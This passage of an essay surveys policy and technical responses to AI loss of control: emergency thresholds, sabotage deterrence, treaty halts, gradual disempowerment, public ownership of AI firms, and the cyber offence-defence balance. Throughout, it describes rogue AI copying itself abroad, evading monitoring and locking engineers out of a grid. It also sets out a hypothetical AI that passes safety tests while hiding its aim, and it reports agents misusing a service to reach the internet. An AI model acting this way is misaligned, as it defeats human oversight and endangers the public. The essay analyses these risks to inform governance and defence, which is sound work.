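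The report also found no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. Even a company that saw every warning sign might therefore not know when to call the government, and the government might not know when to act. Ordinary tools such as firewalls and malware detectors may be too weak to contain the AI, and they may come too late if it already controls important resources. The report recommends mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, better tracking of computing power and regular exercises. California's law, which the governor signed two months after the report appeared, requires some of this reporting but sets no emergency threshold.

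Stix and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how loss of control is defined. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines it so broadly that it includes an AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers". If emergency powers relied on that definition, a coding agent could trigger them by editing a forbidden file, and officials would soon learn to ignore the alerts. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition would trigger them too late, because it applies only once regaining control is extremely difficult, when the best time to act has passed.

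Researchers have proposed sorting AI incidents by how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard the harm is to stop. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Emergency plans are most useful for bounded loss of control. To separate it from deviations, the researchers use the level of economic damage at which US agencies consider an incident a national-level event. This gives officials a useful numerical threshold, but damage appears only after the harm has begun, so an AI system that had quietly copied itself to a thousand servers and done nothing else would still count as a deviation.

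A plan that started earlier would need to rely on signs other than damage, such as unexplained copies of an AI system or attempts to get around monitoring. In February 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience presented a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" for finding worrying behaviour by AI systems in the real world, according to Longterm Wiki. A day later it published a report on how the British government could govern the risk. Gruetzemacher describes the report as a study of the gaps in the government's arrangements.

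### Sabotage as a deterrent

Every emergency plan assumes that someone has already built an AI system dangerous enough to escape. States could instead try to stop one another from building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will do this by threatening sabotage.

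Hendrycks and colleagues begin their argument with a country that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Its rivals are in danger if it loses control of the AI, and also if it keeps control, because it can then dominate them. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they believe its builders can control the AI. Since every great power knows this, none can expect to finish such a project undisturbed. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

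A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then escalate to secret sabotage, perhaps by having an insider tamper with the training data or by making chips fail more often. If that was not enough, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet, then bomb the buildings, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government could try to protect its project by building underground, but this would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep spies off the staff.

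Hendrycks and colleagues would rather not rely on governments to be careful. They fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI if the alternative were losing to a rival. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three in a million chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

The main objection is that deterrence works only if states can see what they are supposed to deter. A nuclear test is easy to detect, but a dangerous AI project may look like any other large data centre. The project may also move quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which AI takes over all AI research and speeds it up tenfold. If foreign spies needed three months to notice, the project would have made what would normally be two and a half years' progress. A nervous government might attack too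 early, perhaps hitting a data centre that only ran chatbots, and start the war that the threats were meant to prevent.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states can make mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) safer, as the nuclear powers did with their own standoff. It recommends that governments explain to each other beforehand how they would escalate, and that they build large data centres far from cities. They could also let rivals inspect their projects, possibly using AI inspectors that report whether a project obeys agreed limits without revealing its secrets. A government that allowed inspections would have less reason to fear a mistaken attack. These steps would help two governments that are already willing to cooperate, but if MAIM depends on that cooperation, it is much less automatic than it first appears.

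The RAND exercise points to a further problem. A rogue AI that attacked a data centre's power supply would be doing what a hostile state is supposed to do under MAIM. If officials could not tell whether an AI or a state was responsible, they might retaliate against the wrong opponent. Sabotage would also do little to stop a system that had already left the data centre.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a different kind of deterrence: making America's AI industry more resilient, so that the country could survive a rival's advances or attacks without having to strike first. They do not want to slow AI down. Their plan conflicts with MAIM on one important point, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's largest data centres to remain vulnerable and want governments to agree not to fortify them. A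 resilient AI industry might make war less tempting, but it would also make a reckless project harder to stop.

### An agreed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, wants states to stop the race to build superintelligence by treaty. Aaron Scher and his colleagues there drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead it. Countries would ban training any AI model using more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit well below what leading companies already use. People could keep using existing AI that was safe. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

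A rough calculation shows how the two limits fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, of which training might use 40%. Sixteen of them would reach the limit after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years.

Someone who hid 16 chips in a basement would therefore pose little danger, but someone who hid a hundred groups of that size and could make them work together efficiently would need only 18 days. Inspectors have to find most of the chips, though not every one.

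Better methods would weaken the limit over time. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a legal training run in three years would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does today. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. That ban would be much harder to enforce, because people can develop new ideas without large buildings or power supplies that would reveal the work.

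Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a halt would work. Armed forces want AI that can hack and operate on its own, so governments would have to give up what they most want. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and keep going too. A treaty that lacked verification would be "toothless", and they expect states to break even a better one unless somebody threatens force.

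Scher and his colleagues agree that the parties would not trust each other, so their proposed treaty relies on tracking chips and checking how people use them. This answers much of the objection about secrecy, at least while training needs large numbers of specialised chips from a few manufacturers. The objection about desire remains, since the researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and President Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The two plans are also more alike than their supporters suggest, because MAIM needs inspections to avoid mistaken attacks and a halt needs some penalty for countries that cheat.

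In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider how a crisis could lead to the global coordination that states now resist. Their institute, Chatham House, wants diplomats to prepare agreements beforehand so that leaders can adopt them quickly. It also suggests measures that would not need a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and a United Nations office could write procedures for cross-border incidents.

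Drafting such agreements takes little effort, and governments that waited until an emergency to start would lose weeks. But a crisis could lead to a halt only if it frightened governments while leaving them in charge, and only if they agreed on what had caused it. If Washington blamed Beijing for an attack by a rogue AI, as some of RAND's participants were ready to do in the first turn, a halt would become even less likely.

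## The case for changing society instead

The treaty that Scher and his colleagues drafted would let people keep using safe existing AI. The same companies would own it, and employers would still save money by replacing staff with it. Some researchers, socialists and activists think the danger comes from this ownership and these incentives, and that protective AI, kill switches and treaties would not change them. They would rather change who owns AI, what people build it for, or how much of society can run without people.

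They disagree about remedies but share an objection to protective AI. Suppose an electricity company lets agents run the grid and buys a guardrail AI to check them. The guardrail works well, so the company lays off the engineers who used to do the checking. Ten years later, nobody there can tell whether the guardrail is right, and the company depends on two kinds of AI instead of one. The incentive to hand over the grid also remains, because agents still cost less than engineers and the people who made the decision still keep the savings.

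Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025) argues bluntly that the danger is tech capitalists using AI to push their own interests, not a robot uprising. But both could be dangers, and a data centre's new owner could still lose control of an AI agent. Bengio would accept much of the complaint about owners, which is partly why he wants non-profit labs to build protective AI. The argument about dependence is harder to dismiss. A company could keep its engineers to avoid depending on AI, but it would be paying them for work that a machine already seemed to do.

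### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this slow route to losing control. People steer modern institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions have also needed people to do nearly all the work, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need has done more to make institutions serve people well. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

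Businesses need workers, and the wages they pay give people money to spend on what they want. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying a café's coffee, and customers can buy it because they earn money from other work. If AI did most of the work, the money would go to the owners of AI, or in effect to AI systems that decided how to spend it, and businesses would cater to those owners or systems.

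Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to tasks that the machines couldn't do. AI may eventually do those too. Employers can copy a trained system as often as they like and don't have to pay it a minimum wage. An employer that insisted on slow human checks could lose its customers to one that didn't. Even the expectation of automation can speed it up. If students believe that AI will soon do accountants' work, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will then have little choice but to use AI.

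A government that relied on wage figures might see no sign of trouble until quite late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from two economists, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People might still be rich by today's standards, through shares or state payments, while making fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. In the worst case, they would struggle to afford necessities, even in a booming economy, because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

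Culture has also depended on people. Ideas used to need human minds to spread, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear too. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data for later models, and some of those models now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. People did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so the example shows only the beginning of a culture that could run without them.

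States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments needed an educated workforce and democracy followed about two generations later. Governments that live on oil revenue can listen less to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Governments also have to be careful what they order because human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a state could replace its soldiers and police with AI.

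People might hope to use one of these institutions to repair another. For example, the state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, giving it economic leverage over the people who were supposed to control it.

This argument relies on history, since no country has yet replaced most of its workers. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes only the feedback that makes things worse. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies and changed what became of them. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Opposition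 would also have far less force if it began after most of the jobs had gone, because a strike depends on the employer still needing the strikers.

### Keeping people necessary

If institutions served people partly because they depended on them, the remedy is to keep people necessary or give them other kinds of power before that dependence ends. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem first. Statisticians could report AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also count how many major company decisions AI systems make, and track whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

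Governments could then limit AI's influence. They could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenues progressively, using some of the money to subsidise human work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A country that adopted these limits alone might also fall behind one that didn't, so people could have the least say in the strongest economies.

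Oversight can also become a formality, even if the law still requires a person to approve each decision. An official who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than half a minute for each.

Other remedies would give people more power, such as faster and more representative democratic procedures, forecasting tools that let people see where a policy is leading, and rules requiring AI systems to produce work people can understand. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests at the speed of other AI systems. These delegates would be a form of protective AI, much like the loyal personal AI that Buterin wants. But Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each protective system with its user would not be enough.

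"Gradual Disempowerment" also calls for research into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and machines working for people. This is closer to a research topic than a remedy, and the paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Who should own AI

Socialist writers have a more specific target, the ownership of AI companies. In June 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that a public fund would hold. The government would vote the shares and have equal representation on each company's board, so that it could block harmful decisions. Sanders argues that the public has a claim to the companies because they built their models from people's books, code, art and conversations.

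Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June. Fortune (2026) reports that it would cover AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and that a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion. A 5% dividend would bring in $350 billion a year, roughly enough to pay every American the $1,000 he wants.

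The votes would do more than the payments to keep AI under control. A government with half the votes could oppose the release of a model that had failed its safety tests without first passing a law about models. But the money would give it a reason not to. If delaying the release cut the companies' value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion on paper. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that a government that profits from AI companies has reason to remove regulations and encourage the use of AI even where it is inappropriate.

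Socialists disagree about whether and how the public should own AI. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella supports public ownership and argues that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry after a crash, they should own it. Cecilia Rikap calls national ownership a trap because people all over the world supplied the data, and she wants international democratic control. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), which describes both positions, would give decisions to the people whose lives AI changes most, including workers whose jobs it threatens, rather than to elected officials. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects public ownership altogether. It argues that AI exists to make workers' knowledge cheap, that a public owner would inherit technology built for that purpose, and that socialists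 should build a movement against it.

President Trump's record supports those who distrust the state as an owner. According to Meyerson (2026), his government has taken or arranged stakes in US Steel, Intel, Westinghouse and about 15 other companies. Meyerson quotes the socialist Michael Harrington, who said that "any idiot can nationalize a company." Harrington thought the hard part was to socialise it, so that the public gained control as well as shares.

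One Jacobin essay proposes doing that through workers' cooperatives, state firms or industrial democracy, in which employees share in running a company. The essay also calls for rebuilding the welfare state, and warns that a basic income alone would leave people buying health care and other services from private companies. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) favours purpose trusts, which would hold AI for a range of public purposes and put those before profit. *AI as commons* proposes that communities own AI tools and infrastructure. Its partial model is the GovAI Coalition, in which hundreds of American public bodies jointly set standards for the AI they buy. The coalition already exists, but it doesn't own a frontier model.

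Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that ownership would be enough. The first is that citizens who live on payments from the state lose influence over it. Norway, which Sanders uses as a model, offers some reassurance, because it has an oil fund worth more than $2 trillion and remains a healthy democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work and pay its taxes, whereas citizens of a country whose income came from AI might do neither.

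The other reason comes from the Industrial Revolution, when English landowners started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs because wealth grew fastest in places they did not own. Half of today's AI companies might likewise have little power if businesses run by AI outgrew them.

### AI that needs people to work

Leading AI laboratories aim to build autonomous systems that outperform humans. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that this goal is confused, since intelligence is social and people are clever largely because they cooperate. It also argues that a laboratory trying to prove its machine is autonomous will put as much money as it can into the machine and involve as few people as possible. By the paper's estimate, about 150 OpenAI employees directed a billion dollars of investment in a single year when developing GPT-3, roughly as much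 per employee as the Soviet planning agency controlled in 1975.

The proposed alternative, called pluralist, is to fund many kinds of technology that help people think and work together. Existing examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's online tools for public consultation. Neither can do much without human participants. Because the technology itself depends on people, no law has to force companies to keep them.

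Siddarth and colleagues use economic history to show that technology can develop in this direction. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that machines would soon end the need for most work. Instead, workers in developed countries received about 70% of national income over the next forty years, the highest and steadiest share on record. Governments pursued full employment, unions were strong, and in the United States from 1947 to 1987 new technology created tasks for people about as fast as it eliminated them. After that, technology replaced workers faster than it created new tasks for them, and their share of income fell.

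Kulveit and colleagues treat labour's share in the United States as stable for a century, while Siddarth and colleagues describe a fall. If there was a fall, people began losing economic influence decades before AI could do much. That would make the problem look more political, and perhaps more reversible, than one caused by AI's abilities alone.

A tool that does nothing without people also can't escape their control. Bengio's Scientist AI has a similar advantage because it predicts but doesn't act. But if one society chose to build cooperative tools, a company elsewhere could still build autonomous agents. Siddarth and colleagues thought in 2021 that general intelligence was too poorly defined to be a meaningful goal. They may still be right, but the companies pursuing that goal have produced agents that can break into other companies' computer systems.

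### Habits, skills and judgement

Others think the remedy lies in how people live and think. For *Cultivating Human Agency* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked hundreds of experts what would help people remain resilient as AI took a larger part in their decisions. Most contributors worried about people handing over their thinking to machines, and wanted schools and other institutions to put more weight on independent judgement.

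The futurist Tracey Follows distinguishes what machines can record about a person, such as purchases and credit scores, from capacities they cannot fully capture, such as judgement and imagination. She wants people to protect these capacities by reflecting and controlling their own attention, and she wants governments to guarantee a right to challenge automated decisions.

Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation, expects most people to hand their work over to AI gradually, without either embracing it or fighting it. He thinks they will let it write the email, then the report, then the reasons for the decision, until their job is to click "approve". He recommends "deliberate friction", meaning pauses in which a person has to think, and "craft zones" where people keep working without automation so that they don't lose their skills. He also wants a named person or institution to answer for every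 harmful decision.

A craft zone would help the electricity company. If its staff ran the grid by hand one day a month, they would be slower on those days, but the company could still manage if it had to switch the agents off. Similarly, in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could erode their skills.

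The essays are opinion pieces and include no tests of whether such habits protect anybody's influence over a society. One essayist, the psychologist Mel Sellick, gives a reason to doubt that personal effort could be enough. Employers, schools and governments have built AI into things people need, so anyone who avoids it is at a disadvantage. Rehn agrees that individuals can't manage this alone and looks to unions, professional associations and school boards. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and that AI may present new dangers faster than people can learn to recognise them.

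### What refusal has won

Unions and protest movements are already acting. *10 reasons to resist AI*, a sympathetic article in Waging Nonviolence, lists their victories. Computer Weekly reports others but doubts that they have changed the overall course of AI.

| Campaign | What it won | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers' strike, 2023 | A contract with limits on how studios use AI | The development of AI itself |
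| Local opposition to data centres | Delays and cancellations that cost companies a reported $156 billion in 2025 | The option of building elsewhere |
| Campaigns against Flock's number-plate cameras | 68 US cities refused or cancelled them | A network of over 83,000 cameras |
| Opposition to Sidewalk Labs in Toronto | Google's parent company gave up a planned "smart" district | The company's other projects |

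The writers' contract is the clearest success, because the writers could stop film and television production and the studios needed them back. This fits what Kulveit and colleagues say about leverage, but it also suggests that writers will lose theirs if studios learn to do without them. Workers inside the AI industry have some of the same power. In February 2025, 339 Kenyans who prepare data for AI models founded the Data Labelers Association, though forming it is their main achievement so far.

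Data-centre protests are the most relevant to losing control of AI, since they affect the supply of compute. At least 142 groups in 24 American states were organising against data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports that more and more local authorities are approving bans, although Congress has not approved the national moratorium that Sanders wanted. The $156 billion figure overstates the companies' losses if it includes the full price of delayed projects, since they may still build many of them. The industry also has plenty of money to absorb delays. According to Guastella's article, investors plan to spend about $700 billion on AI in 2026.

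Many people resist in smaller ways. Some artists alter their images to spoil them as training data, and some website owners trap the programs that collect text for AI companies in endless mazes of pages. Blair Attard-Frost, a Canadian researcher, distinguishes private refusal, such as deleting a chatbot for privacy reasons, from "counter-governance", in which people organise to challenge how companies and states control AI. The distinction is useful because an AI company can survive losing some customers, but it cannot easily build a data centre where the council has refused permission.

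Most of these campaigns were about jobs, surveillance, water or noise, not about AI escaping human control. This may be an advantage, because a movement doesn't have to persuade a town that superintelligence is coming if the town already objects to its electricity bill. But the movement will also stop once the bill falls, even if the data centre then opens.

### Who would act, and how fast

Kulveit and colleagues explain the danger well but can't name anyone who has both the power and the incentive to apply their remedies. Sanders names Congress, and his bill would give the public real votes, but he says much less about how those votes would prevent an accident. Siddarth and colleagues address research funders. The resilience essays call for action from almost everyone, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has failed to act. Unions and local groups can act today, but only on matters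 such as a single contract or building.

Speed is a problem for all of them. By recent estimates, the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months. Past social changes took much longer.

| Change | Time it took | Doublings, if one takes 4 months | Doublings, if one takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers' strike, 2023 | 5 months | about 1 | less than 1 |
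| Defeat of Sidewalk Labs, 2017–2020 | 2½ years | 7 or 8 | about 4 |
| One US presidential term | 4 years | 12 | about 7 |
| British welfare state, from the first state pensions to the National Health Service, 1908–1948 | 40 years | 120 | about 69 |

Seven doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person about three weeks of full-time work, and twelve would turn it into about two years of work. Nobody should expect the trend to last for 120 doublings. This is a problem with using the welfare state as a model, because long before forty years had passed, either AI would have reached some limit or the society that the reformers set out to change would have become a different one.

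The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the length of the tasks AI can do does not measure its power over people. Companies have to buy the systems, reorganise around them and trust them, which may take years. Gradual disempowerment can go no faster than this adoption, so reformers would have more time than the table suggests, at least to prevent this slower route to AI control.

Societies can also change quickly in a crisis. In March 2020 the British government promised to pay most of the wages of employees who had no work because of the pandemic, and employers could claim the money about a month later. The government could act this fast because it already had a payroll tax system that reached nearly every employer. Chatham House similarly hopes that agreements drafted beforehand could speed up diplomacy.

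Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI might cause such a crisis by itself. People act on what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their savings and bring it down. He calls this sudden upheaval a "social singularity", and it could happen before any AI system could take over. It might produce the political will that reformers lack, but they can't rely on it, because it might also cause panic or lead a government to seize AI for its own purposes.

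### A takeover in one weekend

None of these changes would stop a sudden takeover that had already begun. If an agent copied itself abroad and locked engineers out of the grid over a weekend, it would not matter that the public owned half the company it came from. Strikes and civil resistance might still matter afterwards, but they would not contain the copies.

Some of the changes could make such a weekend less likely or less disastrous. Public directors might have voted against testing the agent with an internet connection. With fewer data centres, the agent would have had fewer places to run. If people still did the repairs and knew how to operate the grid by hand, the AI would have needed their help, and they could have kept more things going while they fought it. All these benefits depend on people having made the reforms years earlier, for other reasons.

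Many technical defences need the same slow politics as changing society, even though their supporters can argue that social change is too slow for the emergency they fear most. Someone has to pay for Buterin's air filters, require licences in new AI chips and stockpile food for a blackout. Britain has no kill switch because politicians rejected the idea.

Defenders can also pursue both approaches, because public ownership could help pay for protective AI. If Sanders's fund paid the dividend he expects, 1% of one year's income would be $3.5 billion, more than a hundred times the initial donations to Bengio's LawZero.

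## Whether AI defence keeps pace with AI attack

Whether more money for protective AI would help depends on what security scholars call the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. If it took ten dollars of defence to stop one dollar of attack, people who controlled 90% of the world's AI would still fall short. LeCun's good AI, Bengio's network of labs and Vermeer's hunter all need a better ratio than that.

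Nobody has measured whether AI defence can keep pace with a rogue AI that is fighting to survive. The nearest evidence comes from computer security, where attackers and defenders both already use AI.

### One opening is enough

In July 2025 the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory published *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), an essay on whether an AI that obeys its owners could stop an equally capable AI from taking over. The essay concludes that the answer is uncertain, but argues that the defender has two lasting disadvantages.

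One advantage for an attacking AI is that it chooses where to fight. It might try hacking, biological weapons, persuasion or robots. If it can win in one domain that is enough for a takeover, good defences elsewhere make no difference. This argument is called the "single domain theorem". It is true almost by definition, so the dispute is about which domains would be enough. Its proponents think an extremely deadly biological weapon plausibly would be.

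The same problem exists within computer security. Suppose that a country has 1,000 important systems and that each has a 99.9% chance of surviving an attack. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

To get that down to about 1%, each system would need a 99.999% chance of surviving, so its failure rate would have to fall a hundredfold.

This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently and that a single failure is a disaster, and neither assumption is quite right. Many systems run the same software, so one flaw could expose hundreds of them at once. But breaking into one water company falls far short of controlling a country. If a takeover required five particular systems to fail at once, and their failures were independent, the attacker's chance would be one in a million billion.

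A defensive AI is also handicapped because its owners must obey the law, while a rogue AI can occupy any computer it hacks and steal money to hire people. otto.barten and Martin consider the organisations that might run a defensive AI. A security company can protect its clients' machines but has few rights on anyone else's. The police can act only after a crime and only on their own territory. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but the other country may treat this as an act of war. Defence is harder still if the hostile AI has an owner who wants it to take over or does not believe it is dangerous, because the defenders then cannot simply ask permission to switch it off.

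AI also lowers the cost of a failed attack. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that computer security has long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. A break-in that takes an expert weeks is worth attempting only against a rich target. Suppose an AI agent can make an attempt for $1, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and each success brings in $5,000. The average attempt then brings in $5, so even small targets such as dentists and village councils become worth attacking.

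Zhuo and colleagues consider criminal attackers. A rogue AI might seek control of computers more than money, since neglected machines would be good places to keep copies of itself.

### What defenders have on their side

An intruder also has to get many things right. If it takes 1,000 actions inside a network, and each has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of setting off at least one is about 63%. More actions or better sensors soon bring that chance close to 100%. Defenders can also layer their protections. If an attack has to pass three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks, only one in a thousand gets through.

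otto.barten and Martin favour layers for this reason, and illustrate them with an invented AI that runs a logistics network. It passes its safety tests despite having a hidden aim, and begins to copy itself onto other companies' equipment. Security software notices strange traffic, a separate monitor notices strange use of computing power, and people isolate the AI in time. The story shows how layers should work, but its authors also decided that the monitors would notice.

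Defenders also start with more resources, including money, staff, help from the authorities and the lawful access to data centres that Vermeer counts on. A company that trains a new model can use it for defence before anyone else has it. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to use this advantage by building their own AI hackers, keeping them on closed and audited test networks, and teaching what they learn to AI systems that can only defend.

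Perhaps defenders' most important advantage is that they can change the system they are defending, for example by removing a vulnerable part. After the break-in of July 2026, OpenAI removed from its research environment the software service that its agents had misused to reach the internet, instead of relying on repairs.

Organisations often fail to use these advantages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) records a discussion among about 50 experts in July 2025. They agreed that AI had not yet changed the basic balance in computer security, and one thought that AI would let defenders fix flaws too quickly for attackers to keep up. But they also described security staff who already had too many alerts to read, and companies that could not fit AI tools around their legal obligations. Their judgement of the balance is now out of date,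 but companies probably still face these obstacles.

Military defence moves even more slowly. Generous and colleagues point out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late this century. Such plans depend on roughly foreseeing what technology an enemy will have, which AI makes much harder.

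### When both sides get stronger

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that AI can change the balance between attackers and defenders even if it helps both equally. They imagine a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border achieves little because invaders can go round it, but doubling its length may keep them out. France's Maginot Line had this weakness in 1940, since it did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap.

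Simple models of invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws produce the same pattern. As both sides increase their spending from a low level, the attacker benefits at first because it gets better at finding gaps, but at high levels of spending further increases help the defender, who has fewer gaps left to close.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work in software. A program has 20 flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, each with a chance *p* of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so it can expect to have 20 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws.

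| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance that it has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

If AI raised both sides from 10% to 50%, the defender would be worse off, but an increase from 90% to 99% would help the defender a lot. This supports Buterin's hope that defenders of important software will eventually have the advantage. It also suggests that their position could get worse before it improves, and a rogue AI would need only one successful attack during that period.

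The rows where the defender does well assume it fixes every flaw it finds. If it found 99% of the flaws but fixed only 80% of those, the attacker could expect about four usable flaws instead of 0.2. Developers also keep writing code with new flaws, so the defender has to keep searching.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may apply to defence against drone swarms but probably not to missile defence. An argument about the balance between attack and defence in one domain is therefore weak evidence about another.

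Some people doubt that technology changes the balance between attack and defence much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, bases his case partly on the long record of deaths in conflict, which has no clear trend despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, grants that the missing trend is interesting but objects that deaths do not measure the balance. For example, nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, yet nuclear weapons have killed no one in war since 1945 because governments have been afraid to use them. Deaths depend on people's choices as well as on what weapons can do, and a rogue AI might choose differently.

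### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested automated defenders in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams reached the final. According to Cybersecurity Dive, each had four hours of cloud computing time to run its system on 54 million lines of code, in which DARPA had planted 70 flaws. The rules forbade human help, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025).

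DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each completed task cost about $152, a price that a human specialist would struggle to match.

They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. The failure in C matters because much of the core software in operating systems is written in it.

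The test showed that AI could find and repair flaws cheaply without supervision, but nobody was attacking the software at the same time. The totals also combine the work of seven systems, so a defender with only one would have done worse. AI has since improved a great deal, for attackers as well as defenders.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Microsoft had released a fix about two months before the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, so AI that writes patches in 45 minutes would have made little difference to those hospitals.

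In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI ran programmes that gave defenders early access to their models, so that they could repair software before attackers had equally good tools. The value of this head start depends mostly on how fast defenders can repair flaws. Suppose that defenders have a new model for 90 days before attackers get something similar, and that it quickly finds 1,000 serious flaws. If defenders fix five a day, 550 are still open when the attackers catch up, and if they fix ten a day, 100 are. The number of flaws fixed is therefore a much better measure of success than the number found. A list of known but unfixed flaws is also dangerous to keep, because anyone who steals it doesn't have to search for them.

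Tests of AI attackers need similar care. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses attack ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to break into. If nobody is defending the range, a high score shows that the agent can get past fixed protections, but gives little evidence about whether it could evade defenders who are watching for intruders. The most useful test of the offence-defence balance would put a capable AI on each side and vary how much computing power each one had.

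### The attack on Hugging Face

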